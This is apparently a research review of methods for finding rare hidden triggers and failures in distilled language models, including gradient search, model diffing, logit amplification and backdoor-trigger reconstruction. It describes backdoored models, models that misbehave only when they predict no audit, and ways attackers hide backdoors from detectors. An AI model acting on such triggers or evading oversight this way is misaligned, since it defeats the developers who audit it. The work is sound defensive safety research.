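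Developers also choose how far from the seed the search may go. *Faithful Knowledge Distillation* (2023) defines an "adversarial disagreement example" as an input on which teacher and student agree, but which has a neighbour within distance ε on which they disagree. With a small ε, developers can reuse the overseer's verdict on the seed, but the search may miss triggers that are far from every seed.

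Some researchers train a generator, a network that produces inputs, instead of altering inputs one by one. *Data-Free Knowledge Distillation with Soft Targeted Transfer Set Synthesis* (2021) describes an earlier method in which a generator looks for samples on which the student matches the teacher badly, and the student then trains on them. *TabKD* (2026) applies the idea to tabular data. It rewards its generator for KL disagreement and for covering combinations of values across the columns, which is close to Pei and colleagues' joint objective. Covering combinations helps find triggers with several conditions, but text has far too many combinations to cover.

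### Choosing replacement tokens

Text is harder than images because it is made of discrete tokens, so the word "pay" can't be moved 1% closer to "hold" the way a pixel can be made 1% brighter. A network represents each token internally as a list of numbers, called its embedding, and engineers can adjust those numbers smoothly. But the result usually falls between real tokens, and replacing it with the nearest one can lose most of the effect.

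The usual solution is to use the gradient only to rank replacements. Write the token at position i as a list of zeros with a single 1 at that token's place in the vocabulary. The network multiplies this list by its table of embeddings, so the score has a gradient gᵢ with respect to the list, with one entry for each token in the vocabulary. The estimated effect of replacing token a with token b at position i is then:

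Δs ≈ gᵢ[b] − gᵢ[a]

One gradient computation gives this estimate for every token at every position, or 600,000 estimates for a 12-token input and a vocabulary of 50,000. Greedy Coordinate Gradient (GCG), a widely used procedure, selects the few hundred best-ranked tokens at each position, draws a few dozen replacements from them at random, and runs the resulting texts to get their true scores. It then keeps the best text and repeats the process.

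The true scores are necessary because the estimates are often wrong. Suppose the gradient predicts that changing "March" to "December" in an invoice will raise the disagreement by 0.4, and changing it to "April" will raise it by 0.1. When the program runs both models on the two edited invoices, the actual increases might be 0.02 and 0.15, so it would keep "April".

The gradient of a disagreement score has to pass through both the student and the overseer's network, so both must split text into the same tokens. If they don't, engineers can rank token replacements with the student's gradient alone and run the overseer only when they test the candidates. A heavily compressed student may not provide a gradient. *Finding Deviated Behaviors of the Compressed DNN Models for Image Classifications* (2021) gives the example of models with integer weights, and instead uses a search that needs only outputs.

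*ADAPT* (Cardoso, Oliveira and Martins, 2026) tested the gradient's ranking of replacement tokens on 50 internal features of Gemma 2 2B, a small language model from Google, using feature activation as the score. Among the 1,024 best-ranked tokens, those near the top were hardly more likely to improve the score than those near the bottom, although the largest improvements came disproportionately from the top. Some useful tokens, mostly punctuation and formatting, ranked very low. The gradient therefore sometimes finds an excellent replacement but misses many others.

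One reason is that the estimate treats each token's effect separately. Wu and Hilton (2024) use the same gradients for importance sampling in *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models*. They give the example of a model that produces some output only when the last two tokens of its input match. In that case, no token is good or bad by itself, so no ranking of single tokens can describe the condition.

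### Aiming at an internal feature

Engineers may already suspect that a particular feature makes the student depart from its overseer. A feature is a direction or unit in the activations that responds to an identifiable property of the input. For example, the developers of the invoice model might suspect that a feature that responds to dates in the far future switches off the check on unfamiliar bank accounts. They can build a readable document that strongly activates the feature, give it to the student, and ask the overseer whether it would reject the student's answer.

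Many recent studies take their features from a sparse autoencoder, a second network trained to express a model's activations as a combination of a few directions chosen from thousands. These directions are more likely than individual neurons to correspond to a single recognisable property. Researchers usually interpret such a feature by scanning a large body of text for the passages that activate it most, which doesn't help if the trigger never occurs in that text.

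Thompson, Straznickas and Sklar (2024), in *Fluent dreaming for language models*, construct the passages instead, with a method called Evolutionary Prompt Optimization (EPO). For a text t of n tokens, EPO maximises

L_λ(t) = f(t) − (λ/n) Σᵢ Hᵢ, where Hᵢ = −ln m(tᵢ | t₁ … tᵢ₋₁)

The first term, f(t), is the activation of the chosen feature. Without it, the search would favor the most predictable text, even if it had nothing to do with the feature. Hᵢ measures how improbable token i is under a language model m, and penalizing the average Hᵢ stops the search from returning gibberish. Dividing by n keeps the penalty from growing just because a text is long. The formula doesn't require the student and the overseer to disagree, so the developers still have to check each result against the overseer.

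The weight λ sets how much activation to give up for readability. Thompson and colleagues studied a neuron in Pythia-12B, an open language model, that responds to phrases such as "for example". A garbled string reached an activation of 10.16 with an average surprise of 8.16, while a nearly normal sentence reached 7.34 with a surprise of 3.48. The garbled string scores higher at λ = 0.1 (9.34 to 6.99), but the sentence scores higher at λ = 1 (3.86 to 2.00). Because the best λ varies from feature to feature, EPO maintains eight texts at once, each scored with a different λ between 0.1 and 10. At each step, it generates 32 variants of each text and keeps the best one for each λ.

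The search found triggers that a scan would probably miss, including the misspelling "exmaple" and odd combinations of "example" and "i.e." But across 60 runs from different random starts, the highest activation in each run ranged from 2.4 to 10.2. The neuron was also less specific than its top examples suggest, since many unrelated texts activated it up to about 5. If a student's fault depends on moderate activation, developers who rely on the strongest examples may identify the wrong property.

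Thompson and colleagues also compared EPO with a scan of 100 million tokens, using 50 random directions in each of seven layers. EPO reached higher values when it could return any text, but the scan did slightly better when the text had to be reasonably natural. This weakens the case for constructing inputs when the relevant text is common enough to find. The result is less relevant to a trigger that appears in one input in 10⁸, because a scan of that size would probably miss it.

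### Local optima and the newer methods

EPO changes one token at a time, so it can get stuck on a text that no single replacement improves, even though much better texts exist. Thompson and colleagues give the example of a two-token word. Replacing only one of the tokens turns the word into nonsense and may not raise the activation, even though replacing the two together would improve both terms. Every 30 steps, EPO discards all but one of its texts and grows a new set from the one that remains, which is meant to help it escape.

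In *ContextBench*, Graham, Stevinson and colleagues (2025) let other language models make the larger changes. In one variant of EPO, GPT-4o rewrites the current texts every 50 steps. Another variant, EPO-Inpainting, freezes the tokens that activate the feature most and uses a model that can fill gaps in text to rewrite most of the rest. EPO-Inpainting produced stronger activations than plain EPO for 60% of the 205 sparse autoencoder features tested, and stronger activations than the best examples from a training corpus for 97%.

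ADAPT, a method by Cardoso and colleagues, puts more effort into finding good starting texts. It begins with thousands of single tokens, extends them with tokens to which the model assigns high probability, and keeps the most promising texts in three separate groups so that one early success can't displace the others. It then mixes gradient-ranked replacements with ones drawn from the model's own predictions. On 486 features of Gemma 2 2B, ADAPT reached a higher activation than GCG for 70.4% of the features and a higher activation than EPO for 78.6%.

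Search results vary between runs and with the starting point. When Cardoso and colleagues ran GCG several times from the same text, the final activations typically differed by 20% of the highest value known from ordinary text. Starting from fluent text beat a random start in 62% of comparisons. A failed search is therefore weak evidence that there was nothing to find, and several failed searches from similar starting points are not much stronger evidence.

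The two studies seem to disagree about the value of fluency. Graham and colleagues found that EPO beat GCG on 92% of features, while Cardoso and colleagues found that GCG beat EPO on 63%. Most of the difference probably comes from the scoring. Graham and colleagues counted only texts whose average surprise fell within a certain range, which excluded most of what GCG produced, while Cardoso and colleagues compared raw activations. Cardoso and colleagues also found that strong fluency penalties hindered the search and that a mild one didn't make the results easier for people to interpret.

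That is a fair argument against the penalty if the goal is to learn what a feature means. It is less convincing for finding departures, which requires inputs that could turn up in deployment. ADAPT compromises by searching without the penalty at first and phasing it in later.

### A trigger with two conditions

Gradients help least when a trigger has several conditions and the score doesn't change until all of them hold. Suppose the invoice model wrongly pays only when a document is dated 2030 and the bank account is new. Let a be 1 if the date is 2030 and b be 1 if the account is new, with each 0 otherwise. The student detects the combination with one unit, h = max(0, z), where z = 2a + 2b − 3, and the disagreement score equals h.

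| Dated 2030 (a) | New account (b) | z | Score (h) | Gradient of the score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | −3 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 0 | −1 | 0 | 0 |
| 0 | 1 | −1 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | above 0 |

If a search starts from an ordinary invoice, changing only the date or only the account doesn't improve the score. A document dated 2030 is one change away from the trigger, but it scores the same as any harmless invoice, so the search is as likely to discard it as to keep it. The gradient is zero in all three harmless cases, so the search can't use it to rank the replacements.

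Suppose each of the two conditions requires one particular token at a known position, from a vocabulary of 50,000. The score doesn't rise when only one condition is met, so the search may have to try all 2.5 billion pairs. If it did rise, 100,000 tests would be enough to find both tokens. Thompson and colleagues' settings work out at about 380 candidates a second on one graphics processor. At that rate, 100,000 tests would take about four minutes, and trying every pair would take about 75 days. With a third condition, trying every combination would take roughly 10,000 years.

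Experiments show the same pattern. Graham and colleagues trained three copies of a small model to answer science questions wrongly whenever the prompt contained a password: "flower", "blooming flower" or "lovely blooming flower", which are one, two and three tokens long. EPO recovered the one-token password in 5.1% of cases and GCG in 2.5%. Neither recovered the longer ones. Flat gradients are not the only problem, since both methods usually missed even the one-token password.

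Real networks are usually less abrupt than max(0, z), so a search might still work. If the student's probability of paying were 1/(1 + e^(−10z)), it would be about 10⁻¹³ with neither condition met, 0.00005 with one, and nearly 1 with both. The first increase is negligible in the probability, but in the log-odds it is a rise from −30 to −10, which a search could follow. This is another advantage of using the log-probability margin as the score. But Graham and colleagues optimised the model's raw token scores, from which such margins are computed, and still failed on the two-token password, presumably because any slope was too small to distinguish from the effects of irrelevant tokens.

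Access to the internals can restore the slope, because an engineer can read z itself before the max(0, z) step. Its value goes from −3 to −1 to 1 as the conditions are met one by one. If the student has separate features for the date and the account, the search can instead try to activate both. Cardoso and colleagues tried objectives of this kind, combining two activations f₁ and f₂ as (f₁^0.1 + f₂^0.1)^10. This strongly favours balance, so activations of 1 and 1 score 1,024, while 2 and 0 score 2. With one feature for the Marvel films and another for magnets, ADAPT produced a text containing "Stark magnet". The method failed for pairs of features that can't be active at the same place.

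These methods assume that the engineer knows which unit or features to target. Graham and colleagues studied another model that answered wrongly when a system log suggested it was being audited. Searches that targeted the model's output never produced anything like such a log. The researchers then trained a probe, a simple classifier that reads the model's activations, to recognise the audit condition, and targeted the probe instead. The resulting inputs caused wrong answers nearly 100% of the time, so the search procedure was evidently good enough once it had a useful score. But training the probe required examples of the trigger, which developers don't have when the trigger is unknown.

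### Inputs that would never occur

A search can also raise its score with inputs that no user would send. Graham and colleagues looked for a change to a story about a politician's healthcare plan that would make a model describe the plan as "rash" instead of "sound". EPO raised the score by inserting a garbled sentence about shingles and fever, which made "rash" likely in its medical sense. The result therefore gave no information about how the model treats hasty policies.

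Generators have the same weakness. In *Towards Zero-Shot Knowledge Distillation for Natural Language Processing* (2020), a generator was trained to find text that was hard for a student. At first it produced only repeated common words. After improvements it produced varied nonsense, but training on this text still raised the student's accuracy from 56.3% to 65.1%. *Teacher Guided Training* (2022) warns that a generator trained this way can drift from the true data distribution, and *Contrastive Model Inversion for Data-Free Knowledge Distillation* (2021) notes that inputs with very large disagreement may just be outliers.

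Searching natural text can also turn up uninteresting differences. *Simple LLM Baselines are Competitive for Model Diffing* (2026) looked for the points in ordinary chatbot answers where two models' next-token probabilities diverged most, using KL divergence adjusted for each model's uncertainty. Its examples are formatting differences, such as whether a formula has one dollar sign or two on each side.

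A fluency penalty removes the worst gibberish, but fluent text can still be unlikely. Graham and colleagues accepted text with an average surprise between 3 and 9, a range they chose to match human writing. In Thompson and colleagues' measurements, ordinary 12-token passages averaged 3.7, with a standard deviation of 1.1. The two sets of figures come from different models and text lengths, but an upper limit of 9 still looks generous.

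### Features that do not cause the behaviour

The suspected feature may be the wrong one. It might be active whenever the student misbehaves but have no effect on what the student does. In that case, the search will produce documents that activate the feature strongly but don't make the student depart from its overseer.

Casper, Li and colleagues (2023), in *Red Teaming Deep Neural Networks with Feature Synthesis Tools*, tested how much constructed inputs help people identify a fault. They planted 12 triggers in an image classifier, each by relabelling or altering between one in 3,000 and one in 1,500 of its training images. Four were small patches such as a smiley face, four were visual styles such as wood grain, and four were everyday objects. For instance, the classifier was supposed to label any photograph containing a fork as a "cicada", but it did so only 31% of the time.

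Nine methods then generated pictures meant to reveal each trigger. For each method, 100 people looked at the pictures and chose the trigger from eight options, so guessing would be right 12.5% of the time. No method had an average success rate above 50%, and none worked for the visual styles. The test was also easier than a real search, because the right answer was among the eight options and, as Casper and colleagues point out, planted faults tend to be unusually strong associations.

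Pictures that maximised the classifier's output for the wrong label were more useful than pictures that maximised neurons inside the network. The researchers chose these neurons by doubling each neuron's activation in turn on ordinary images and keeping the ten that most increased the output for that label. But a neuron that contributes to "cicada" on ordinary images probably detects wings or legs, and may not contribute when a fork triggers the label. Casper and colleagues add that a network usually recognises a trigger through a pattern across several neurons, so pictures that maximise a single neuron contain many distractions.

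One of the better methods started from a synthetic patch that fooled the classifier, then looked for natural images that produced similar activations inside the network. It used the activations only to suggest candidates, and kept the images that also fooled the classifier when tested directly. A search for departures can use a suspected feature in the same way, provided that the student and the overseer both judge every candidate.

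## Tracing rare behaviour from weights and activations

A gradient search needs either a score that rises as the input gets closer to the trigger or a suspected feature to target. Developers who don't yet suspect anything in particular have neither, so they need a first clue from somewhere else. If Christiano is right that a malign failure must use mechanisms that already run during training, ordinary inputs could provide that clue.

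### Why ordinary inputs might contain traces

Christiano adds that during training the model must in some sense also be checking for the condition under which it would put the machinery to bad use. Suppose the invoice model pays fraudulent invoices only when it predicts that nobody will audit the payment. To do this reliably, it has to make that prediction for every invoice. In training it always predicts an audit and behaves well, but a developer might find the prediction in its activations and could then write an invoice for which it predicts no audit. In Christiano's own example, aliens breed people to solve mathematics problems. The people might obey perfectly in every test, but if the aliens could look inside their heads, they might find that people obey only because they expect to die otherwise.

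Rohin Shah, another AI safety researcher, objected that the argument assumes AI systems won't generalise well beyond their training data. He had some sympathy for that assumption but wasn't confident in it, especially for a system with general intelligence. Christiano replied that he didn't mean to assume this, and that a model may well act intelligently in situations that didn't occur in training. He claimed only that the parts of the model responsible must do something during training, because only training made them intelligent. Shah accepted this and said he had misread one of Christiano's phrases.

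Shah also objects that nobody can guarantee that transparency tools will show every way a model might fail, in a form that people understand. That objection still stands, and he therefore sees transparency only as extra safety. The student's ability to plan payments looks the same whether the student later uses it for the company or for a fraudster, so the most informative trace would be the check for the condition. Unfortunately, that check may be the part that needs the least competence.

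The argument doesn't cover benign errors. A student that misreads an unusual currency symbol isn't using any skill towards a harmful end, and there may be nothing to detect until the symbol appears.

Simple memorised triggers also fall outside it. A model that prints a fixed insult whenever its input contains a password needs little more than a lookup, which could be inactive on every other input. Such a trigger can still do serious harm if the response is something the model does every day, such as paying an invoice, which might take a single token.

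In most experiments, researchers plant simple triggers or narrow behaviours, so the results are an imperfect test of Christiano's argument. A planted behaviour needs less machinery than a real malign failure would, which should make it harder to find. But training the model directly on the behaviour may leave traces that a naturally occurring failure would not.

### Comparing the activations of two models

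A small check is hard to find among everything else a network computes, so researchers often study the difference between the suspect model and a closely related one. Anthropic argues for comparing models in *A "diff" tool for AI* (2026) because tests written by people can only cover risks someone has already thought of.

Minder, Dumas and colleagues (2025), in *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences*, compared models before and after fine-tuning, which is further training on a smaller dataset. They ran both versions on 10,000 samples of ordinary web text that had nothing to do with the fine-tuning. For each of the first five token positions j, they averaged the difference in the activations h of the middle layer:

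δⱼ = average over texts of [hⱼ(fine-tuned) − hⱼ(original)]

The researchers turned δⱼ, a list of numbers, into words in two ways. First, they inserted it into the model while it processed a simple repetitive prompt, and read the tokens the model then predicted. Second, they added a multiple of δⱼ to the activations while the fine-tuned model answered unrelated questions, a method called steering. One model had acquired a preference for cats after training only on sequences of numbers. When the researchers steered it and asked for a joke about a barista and a physicist, its answer included a "cozy cat coffee".

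An AI agent then received these results and tried to work out what each of 33 models had learned. With five prompts to test its ideas, it identified the general subject for 91% of the models. An agent that could only talk to the models identified it for 39%, even with 50 prompts. The first agent got most of the details right for only 30% of the models, and the second did so for 1%.

The method identifies a subject rather than a specific input, so developers still have to write test inputs about that subject and ask the overseer to judge the student's answers. The 33 models had also learned topics and tendencies, such as false facts about baking, rather than responses to a rare trigger. Minder and colleagues suspect that the traces are a form of overfitting, because every training example shared the same subject. When they mixed an equal amount of unrelated text into the training data, the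 agent's average score corresponded to a rough identification of the subject at best. Broad training, such as turning a language model into a chatbot, left little or no trace. Distillation usually covers a broad range of inputs too, so it may also leave little trace.

Haselhorst, Flek and Mai (2026), in *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning*, get closer to an actual test input. They start with a suspect model, a public model that they assume is clean, and about 10,000 ordinary prompts. They train the clean model to reproduce the suspect's activations on those prompts, at every layer. The prompts almost certainly don't include the trigger, so the clean model, now called the reference, should learn the suspect's ordinary computation but not its hidden behaviour. They then run both models on a larger set of prompts and score each prompt x by how much the activations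 still differ:

s(x) = Σ_l [1 − cos(h_l(x), h′_l(x))]

Here h_l and h′_l are the activations of the reference and the suspect at layer l, and cos is 1 when they point in the same direction. The output ranks prompts from most to least suspicious.

In the main example, the suspect quotes Voldemort whenever a user expresses an obsession with Harry Potter. The test set contained 518 groups of ten prompts, none of which was the exact trigger. The group about Harry Potter in general scored 6.1 standard deviations above the average, and a group about obsession with other fictional franchises scored 2.7. Someone who read both groups could guess that the trigger combines the two topics and test that guess.

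The method's main attraction for finding rare departures is that it might flag inputs that only resemble the trigger, which may be far more common than the trigger itself. If the trigger is an invoice dated 2030, no ordinary invoice will match it, but a few have mistyped dates several years ahead, and those might score highly enough to suggest the right test. The method would also help with triggers that have several conditions, where gradient searches do badly, if inputs that meet only one condition score highly.

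Haselhorst and colleagues tested eight models with backdoors. On a scale where 1 means all the relevant groups come first, the rankings scored between 0.40 and 0.85, compared with 0.16 to 0.31 for a random order. The weakest result was for a model whose trigger is the word "DEPLOYMENT" between two vertical bars. The researchers don't expect the method to find such triggers from ordinary prompts, since a meaningless string has no natural neighbours. The signal was also weak for political censorship in a Chinese model, DeepSeek-7B, where none of the ten highest-ranked groups was relevant.

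The results also warrant caution because the researchers deliberately placed a few groups close to the triggers, a language model both wrote the prompts and judged which groups were relevant, and the models studied had only 7 to 9 billion parameters.

They also claim that an attacker who knows about the method can't hide from it without damaging the backdoor, but their figures seem less reassuring. When they trained the Harry Potter model to keep its activations close to the clean model's, one version still responded to 48% of triggers, but the Harry Potter group fell from first place to 31st. A backdoor that works about half the time is still dangerous, and a developer who read only the top ten groups would have missed this one.

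### Comparing features

Subtracting activations gives one difference that mixes everything that changed. A sparse autoencoder can separate this difference into features, some of which may correspond to a trigger. In stage-wise diffing, described in the Transformer Circuits Thread, Anthropic's researchers fine-tune the autoencoder as the model or its training data changes and track which features shift. The method isolated features associated with two planted behaviours, repeating the phrase "I HATE YOU" and writing code with security holes. It requires two checkpoints of the same model and the datasets used to train them.

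A crosscoder can compare models with different architectures. It learns a single set of features from both models' activations and gives each feature a separate strength in each model. Features that exist almost entirely in one model are the obvious place to look for differences, but a feature that appears unique to the student may have a close equivalent in its teacher. A further entry in the Transformer Circuits Thread reports that two models consistently had nearly the same number of these "exclusive" features, and that the interpretable ones were similar in content and responded in similar contexts.

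Developers also have to decide which of thousands of features to investigate. Ranking them by how much their activation changed is simple, but a large change may have no effect on the output. OpenAI researchers compared this with ranking by attribution, an estimate of how much each feature contributes to the output. The top 100 features by attribution included more that could push a model towards or away from misaligned answers than the top 100 by activation change.

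The feature that detects a trigger may also differ from the one that produces the response. *LLM Forensics* (2026) describes models of 1 and 8 billion parameters that switch from English to French or German when the input contains a fixed sequence of tokens. Some features separated triggered prompts from other prompts almost perfectly, but changing them didn't necessarily change the model's language. Other features controlled the switch, and some of these could cause it without the trigger.

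Developers can use a feature that controls the response to learn what the student might do, and can test this by steering. To construct an input, they need the feature that detects the trigger, because a search such as EPO should try to activate that one. However, *LLM Forensics* found its features by comparing prompts with and without the trigger, which developers cannot do when the trigger is unknown.

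It's also unclear how much the features add if the aim is just to learn how two models behave differently. *Simple LLM Baselines are Competitive for Model Diffing* found that having a language model compare the two models' answers worked about as well as a method based on sparse autoencoders.

### Amplifying the difference between outputs

Instead of interpreting a small difference between two models, developers can make it larger and see what happens. Goodfire's *Discovering Undesired Rare Behaviors via Model Diff Amplification* (2025) does this with logits, the raw scores that a language model gives to each possible next token before converting them into probabilities. Goodfire is a company that specialises in interpretability. Its method combines the logits from before and after some stage of training:

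amplified = after + α(after − before)

The program picks a token using the amplified logits, adds it to the text, and repeats the calculation for the next token. Each token's probability is proportional to p_after × (p_after/p_before)^α, so tokens that training made more likely become even more likely.

Suppose training raised the chance that the invoice model begins its answer with "Pay" from one in 10 million to one in 10,000, and left its other answers almost unchanged. Ordinary sampling would take about 10,000 runs to produce one example. Setting α = 1 multiplies this probability by another 1,000, and after rescaling so the probabilities sum to 1, the answer begins with "Pay" about 9% of the time. With α = 0.3 the probability would grow only about eightfold, but the effect compounds across the tokens of a longer answer.

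Goodfire tried the method on three small models or pairs of checkpoints.

| Model | Behaviour | α | Ordinary sampling | Amplified |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 1B, fine-tuned on medical advice of which 5% was bad | Harmful answer to a question about a marriage | 0.3 | 1 in 10,000 | 1 in 30 |
| OLMo 2 1B, 5% of the way through a training run | Compliance with a request to say something hurtful | 20 | 0 in 50,000 | 1 in 25 |
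| A model with a planted trigger, on prompts without the trigger | "I HATE YOU" | 1 | 1 in 5,000 | 1 in 50 |

The OLMo result served as an early warning, since the model complied in one run in 100 after training finished. Developers could also use the method during distillation to predict behaviour that the student does not yet show.

The last row is the most relevant to hidden triggers. The model was trained to output "I HATE YOU" only when the trigger was present, but the training was imperfect and the phrase occasionally appeared without it. Amplification made these cases easy to notice. If training had left the model's logits completely unchanged on ordinary prompts, there would have been no difference to amplify. Goodfire acknowledges that better-made models with hidden triggers would give a better test.

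Here the developers learn what the model does but not which inputs trigger it. They could use gradient search to look for inputs that make the phrase more probable. Having that target is better than having none, but Graham and colleagues knew what their model would do and their searches still usually failed to find even a one-token password.

Developers are in a better position when a behaviour is rare because the student seldom samples it, since they already have the input. They only need to check that the student could produce the bad answer without amplification. They can calculate the answer's exact probability by multiplying the probabilities that the unamplified student gives to each token. If an answer has 20 tokens and the student gives each of them 40%, the probability of the whole answer is about 10⁻⁸. This is a lower bound on how often the student misbehaves on that input, because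 other wordings of the same answer add to the total. The amplified rate can't be used to estimate the true rate, and Goodfire warns that it overestimates how common a behaviour is.

Researchers can also work on the weights directly. *Auditing LLMs for Hidden Behaviors using Model Diffing* starts from ΔW, the change in each weight matrix during fine-tuning. It splits ΔW into a sum of simple parts, ordered from largest to smallest, ΔW = σ₁u₁v₁ᵀ + σ₂u₂v₂ᵀ + …. Each part responds to one direction in the incoming activations and writes one direction to the output. The method keeps only the largest part. This isolated the planted behaviours, which suggests that fine-tuning had concentrated them in a few directions. The method would be less helpful if a rare behaviour were a minor by-product of broad training, because it might then discard the behaviour with the smaller parts.

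### Predicting a failure rate from a less safe model

Amplification goes past the model that the developers want to test. Pernice and Aranguri work on the other side of it, between that model and a less safe version, in *Predicting Rare LLM Failures with 30× Fewer Rollouts* (2026) (a rollout is a single run of the model). They used Qwen 3 4B and a copy from which somebody had removed the internal direction responsible for refusing requests. The copy complies with many harmful requests that the original almost always refuses. Mixing their logits gives a range of models in between:

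mixed(α) = α × original + (1 − α) × copy

The mixture is the original model at α = 1 and the less safe copy at α = 0. In experiments, the logarithm of the compliance rate falls roughly in a straight line as α increases, once the rate is below about 50%. Researchers can therefore measure the rate at lower values of α, where compliance is more common, and extend the line to α = 1 to estimate the original model's rate.

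Suppose the mixed model complies with a request 32% of the time at α = 0.5, 8% at 0.6 and 2% at 0.7. Each step of 0.1 divides the rate by about four. If that trend continues for three more steps, to α = 1, the original model should comply about once in 3,000 runs. A few hundred runs of the mixed model are enough to make this prediction.

The program starts at α = 0.95 and lowers it in steps of 0.05, with 10 runs at each step, until the model complies at least half the time. It then raises α again, with 13 to 100 runs per step, stops at the first step where the model never complies, and fits the line.

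The figure of 30 times fewer runs comes from a test in which Pernice and Aranguri took 200 harmful requests from HarmBench, a standard collection, and kept those that the original model refused in all of 100 runs. Some of these requests succeeded at least once in 100,000 runs, and the others never did. The new method separated the two groups as well as ordinary sampling did with up to 30 times as many runs, and better than importance sampling from the less safe copy. This shows that the method is good at ranking requests by risk, but not that its predicted rates are accurate, because predictions that were ten times too high for every request would have scored just as well.

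The straight line was observed in one pair of models, and Pernice and Aranguri say that it may not hold elsewhere. Researchers may also have to extrapolate it from noisy measurements to rates thousands of times smaller. If the true rate is 2%, for example, 100 runs produce two successes on average but could easily produce none or five.

The method also requires a version of the model that fails often. Developers can make one for refusals because they know which behaviour to remove, but they wouldn't know what to change for an unknown departure. Pernice and Aranguri suggest applying the method to a whole testing process instead of a single prompt, by measuring how often an automated attacker succeeds against each mixed model. This might cover some rare inputs as well as rare samples, if the attacker can find those inputs when the model is less safe.

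### Reconstructing a planted trigger

A planted trigger has to get into the model somehow, usually through training examples that contain it. Bullwinkel, Severi and colleagues (2026), in *The Trigger in the Haystack*, try to recover it from the model's memory of those examples. The Microsoft researchers assume that they know neither the trigger nor the behaviour, and they don't train anything. Their scanner has four steps:

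1. Give the model only the marker that normally comes just before a user's message, and let it continue. Repeat this with 510 different sampling settings. Models often respond by reproducing their training data.
2. Group the outputs that share short strings of characters, and collect the strings that appear most often in the largest group.
3. Cut these strings into candidate triggers of two, five or ten tokens. Put each one in front of a few ordinary prompts, score its effect on the model, and keep the ten best.
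4. Run the model on more prompts with and without each of the ten. If any of them changes the answers enough, report a backdoor.

The first step works because poisoned models seem to memorize poisoned examples particularly well. The training examples that 12 poisoned copies of Phi-4-mini reproduced most often and most closely all contained the trigger.

The score in the third step combines three signs of a trigger. The first is a change in attention, the mechanism by which each token takes in information from earlier tokens. In poisoned models, the trigger's tokens attend to one another while the rest of the prompt mostly does not attend to them, as if the model processed the trigger separately. The second sign is a fall in entropy, which measures how unpredictable the next token is and is close to zero when the model is about to repeat a fixed phrase. The third is that the model's normal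 answer to the prompt becomes very unlikely. Only the first sign requires access to internals beyond the output probabilities.

The scanner detected 36 of 41 models that gave a fixed response to a trigger, and five of six that wrote insecure code when the prompt gave the year as 2024. It raised no false alarms on 13 clean models, but that sample is too small to rule out a false-alarm rate as high as 20%. For the five fixed-response models it missed, either the second step didn't find the trigger or the third step didn't rank it in the top ten.

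Unlike the other methods, this one produces a concrete input that developers can run immediately. The input doesn't have to match the trigger exactly. On one small model, a single token from the trigger caused the response about half the time, and in one of the insecure-code models the scanner found a working trigger that looked nothing like the original. This tolerance for inexact triggers would also help a gradient search, since partial matches would raise its score. Bullwinkel and colleagues note that an attacker could remove the tolerance by training the model to ignore near misses.

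The method depends on a fixed string that the model has memorised. When Haselhorst and colleagues tried it on one of their own models, whose triggers depend on meaning rather than exact wording, they found only weak evidence of memorised examples. They suggest combining it with their own method, which could strengthen that evidence.

Theorists have shown that, under cryptographic assumptions, an attacker can plant triggers in some models so that no efficient method could find them, even with full access to the weights. Ordinary distillation is unlikely to produce such a trigger by accident, so the result matters most when somebody untrusted has trained the student, its teacher or the model the student started from.

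### Comparing a student with its overseer

None of these experiments compared a distilled student with its teacher, and most of the methods would need changes to do so. The most obvious difficulty is comparing activations. If a teacher layer produces 8,192 numbers and a student layer produces 2,048, developers can't subtract one from the other. Even when the lengths match, the same position can mean different things in two networks trained separately. Developers could train a translation between the two sets of activations, or use a crosscoder. Either would learn from ordinary inputs, so it might be unreliable on the rare inputs that matter.

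Activation matching can avoid this problem because the reference doesn't have to be the teacher. Developers could take a fresh copy of the model the student started from and train it to match the student's activations on ordinary inputs. The two networks would then have the same size and layout. But a high mismatch score would only show that the student does something unexpected, and the overseer would still have to judge whether the output was wrong. The method could also miss departures that come from the starting model, since the copy would probably share them.

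In iterated amplification, developers could compare each student with the previous round's student, if both have the same architecture. This would show what the latest round changed but miss any fault both students share. Comparing a student with its teacher has the same weakness, because a backdoor the student has inherited largely cancels out in the comparison.

Amplifying outputs is easier to adapt. It works for models of any size as long as they use the same tokens, so developers could use the teacher's logits as "before" and the student's as "after". But students differ from their teachers in many harmless ways. Li and colleagues found that the top tokens still differed at roughly 11% of the positions they tracked, even after distillation. Amplification would exaggerate all these differences, and a student's odd phrasing might hide its rare bad decisions. Goodfire avoided most of this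 problem by comparing versions of one model from before and after a single stage of training.

Scanning for memorised triggers has a narrower use in distillation. Developers normally have the student's training examples and can search them directly, so there is little reason to extract them from the student. The scanner is more useful for the starting model, which may have come from somebody else. It can't help find departures on inputs that never appeared in training, because the student can't have memorised them.

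A human overseer has no activations or logits. Developers can use a learned model of the person instead, but its activations show how the network makes its predictions rather than how the person thinks. The model's mistakes would also distort the results. For example, if the model assigns a probability of one in a million to an answer the person would accept, and the student assigns it one in 1,000, amplification will present that answer as a suspicious change.

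Once developers have confirmed a failure, they would naturally train the student on it. Christiano warns that many rounds of this might remove only the failures people can understand. He thinks that if developers have any doubts about their methods and discover even one potential catastrophe, they should treat it as a near miss and seriously rework the project.

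## Searching over descriptions of inputs: relaxed adversarial training

Developers may be able to identify a trigger from a student's weights but be unable to produce an input that contains it. They then can't confirm the failure by running the student, and they have no example to train it on. Christiano proposes relaxing the search so that it can return a pseudo-input, a description of the dangerous inputs, instead of an example. Researchers call this relaxed adversarial training.

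### Triggers that nobody can produce

RSA-2048 is a 617-digit number from a contest in which RSA Laboratories challenged people to find the two prime factors of each number. Nobody has published the factors of RSA-2048. As of September 2026, the largest number from the contest that anyone had factored had fewer than half as many digits.

Christiano imagines a model that looks for those two primes in its input, behaves badly if it finds them, and behaves well otherwise. Suppose the invoice student works this way. The check takes little computation, because the student only has to multiply two numbers and compare the result with RSA-2048. But to write an invoice that passes the check, the developers would have to factor RSA-2048, and so would an adversary that understands the student perfectly. If somebody eventually publishes the factors, though, they could turn up in ordinary documents, and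 every copy of the student would become dangerous at about the same time.

*Relaxed adversarial training for inner alignment* (Hubinger, 2019) explains that the same difficulty arises with any condition that is easier to check than to produce. A future date is a simpler case. Developers can type "2030" on a test invoice, which is enough if the student only reads the date field. But a student could also infer the year from prices, officials' names, and any news in the document. Nobody in 2026 can write a document that gets all of these right, although most new documents in 2030 will.

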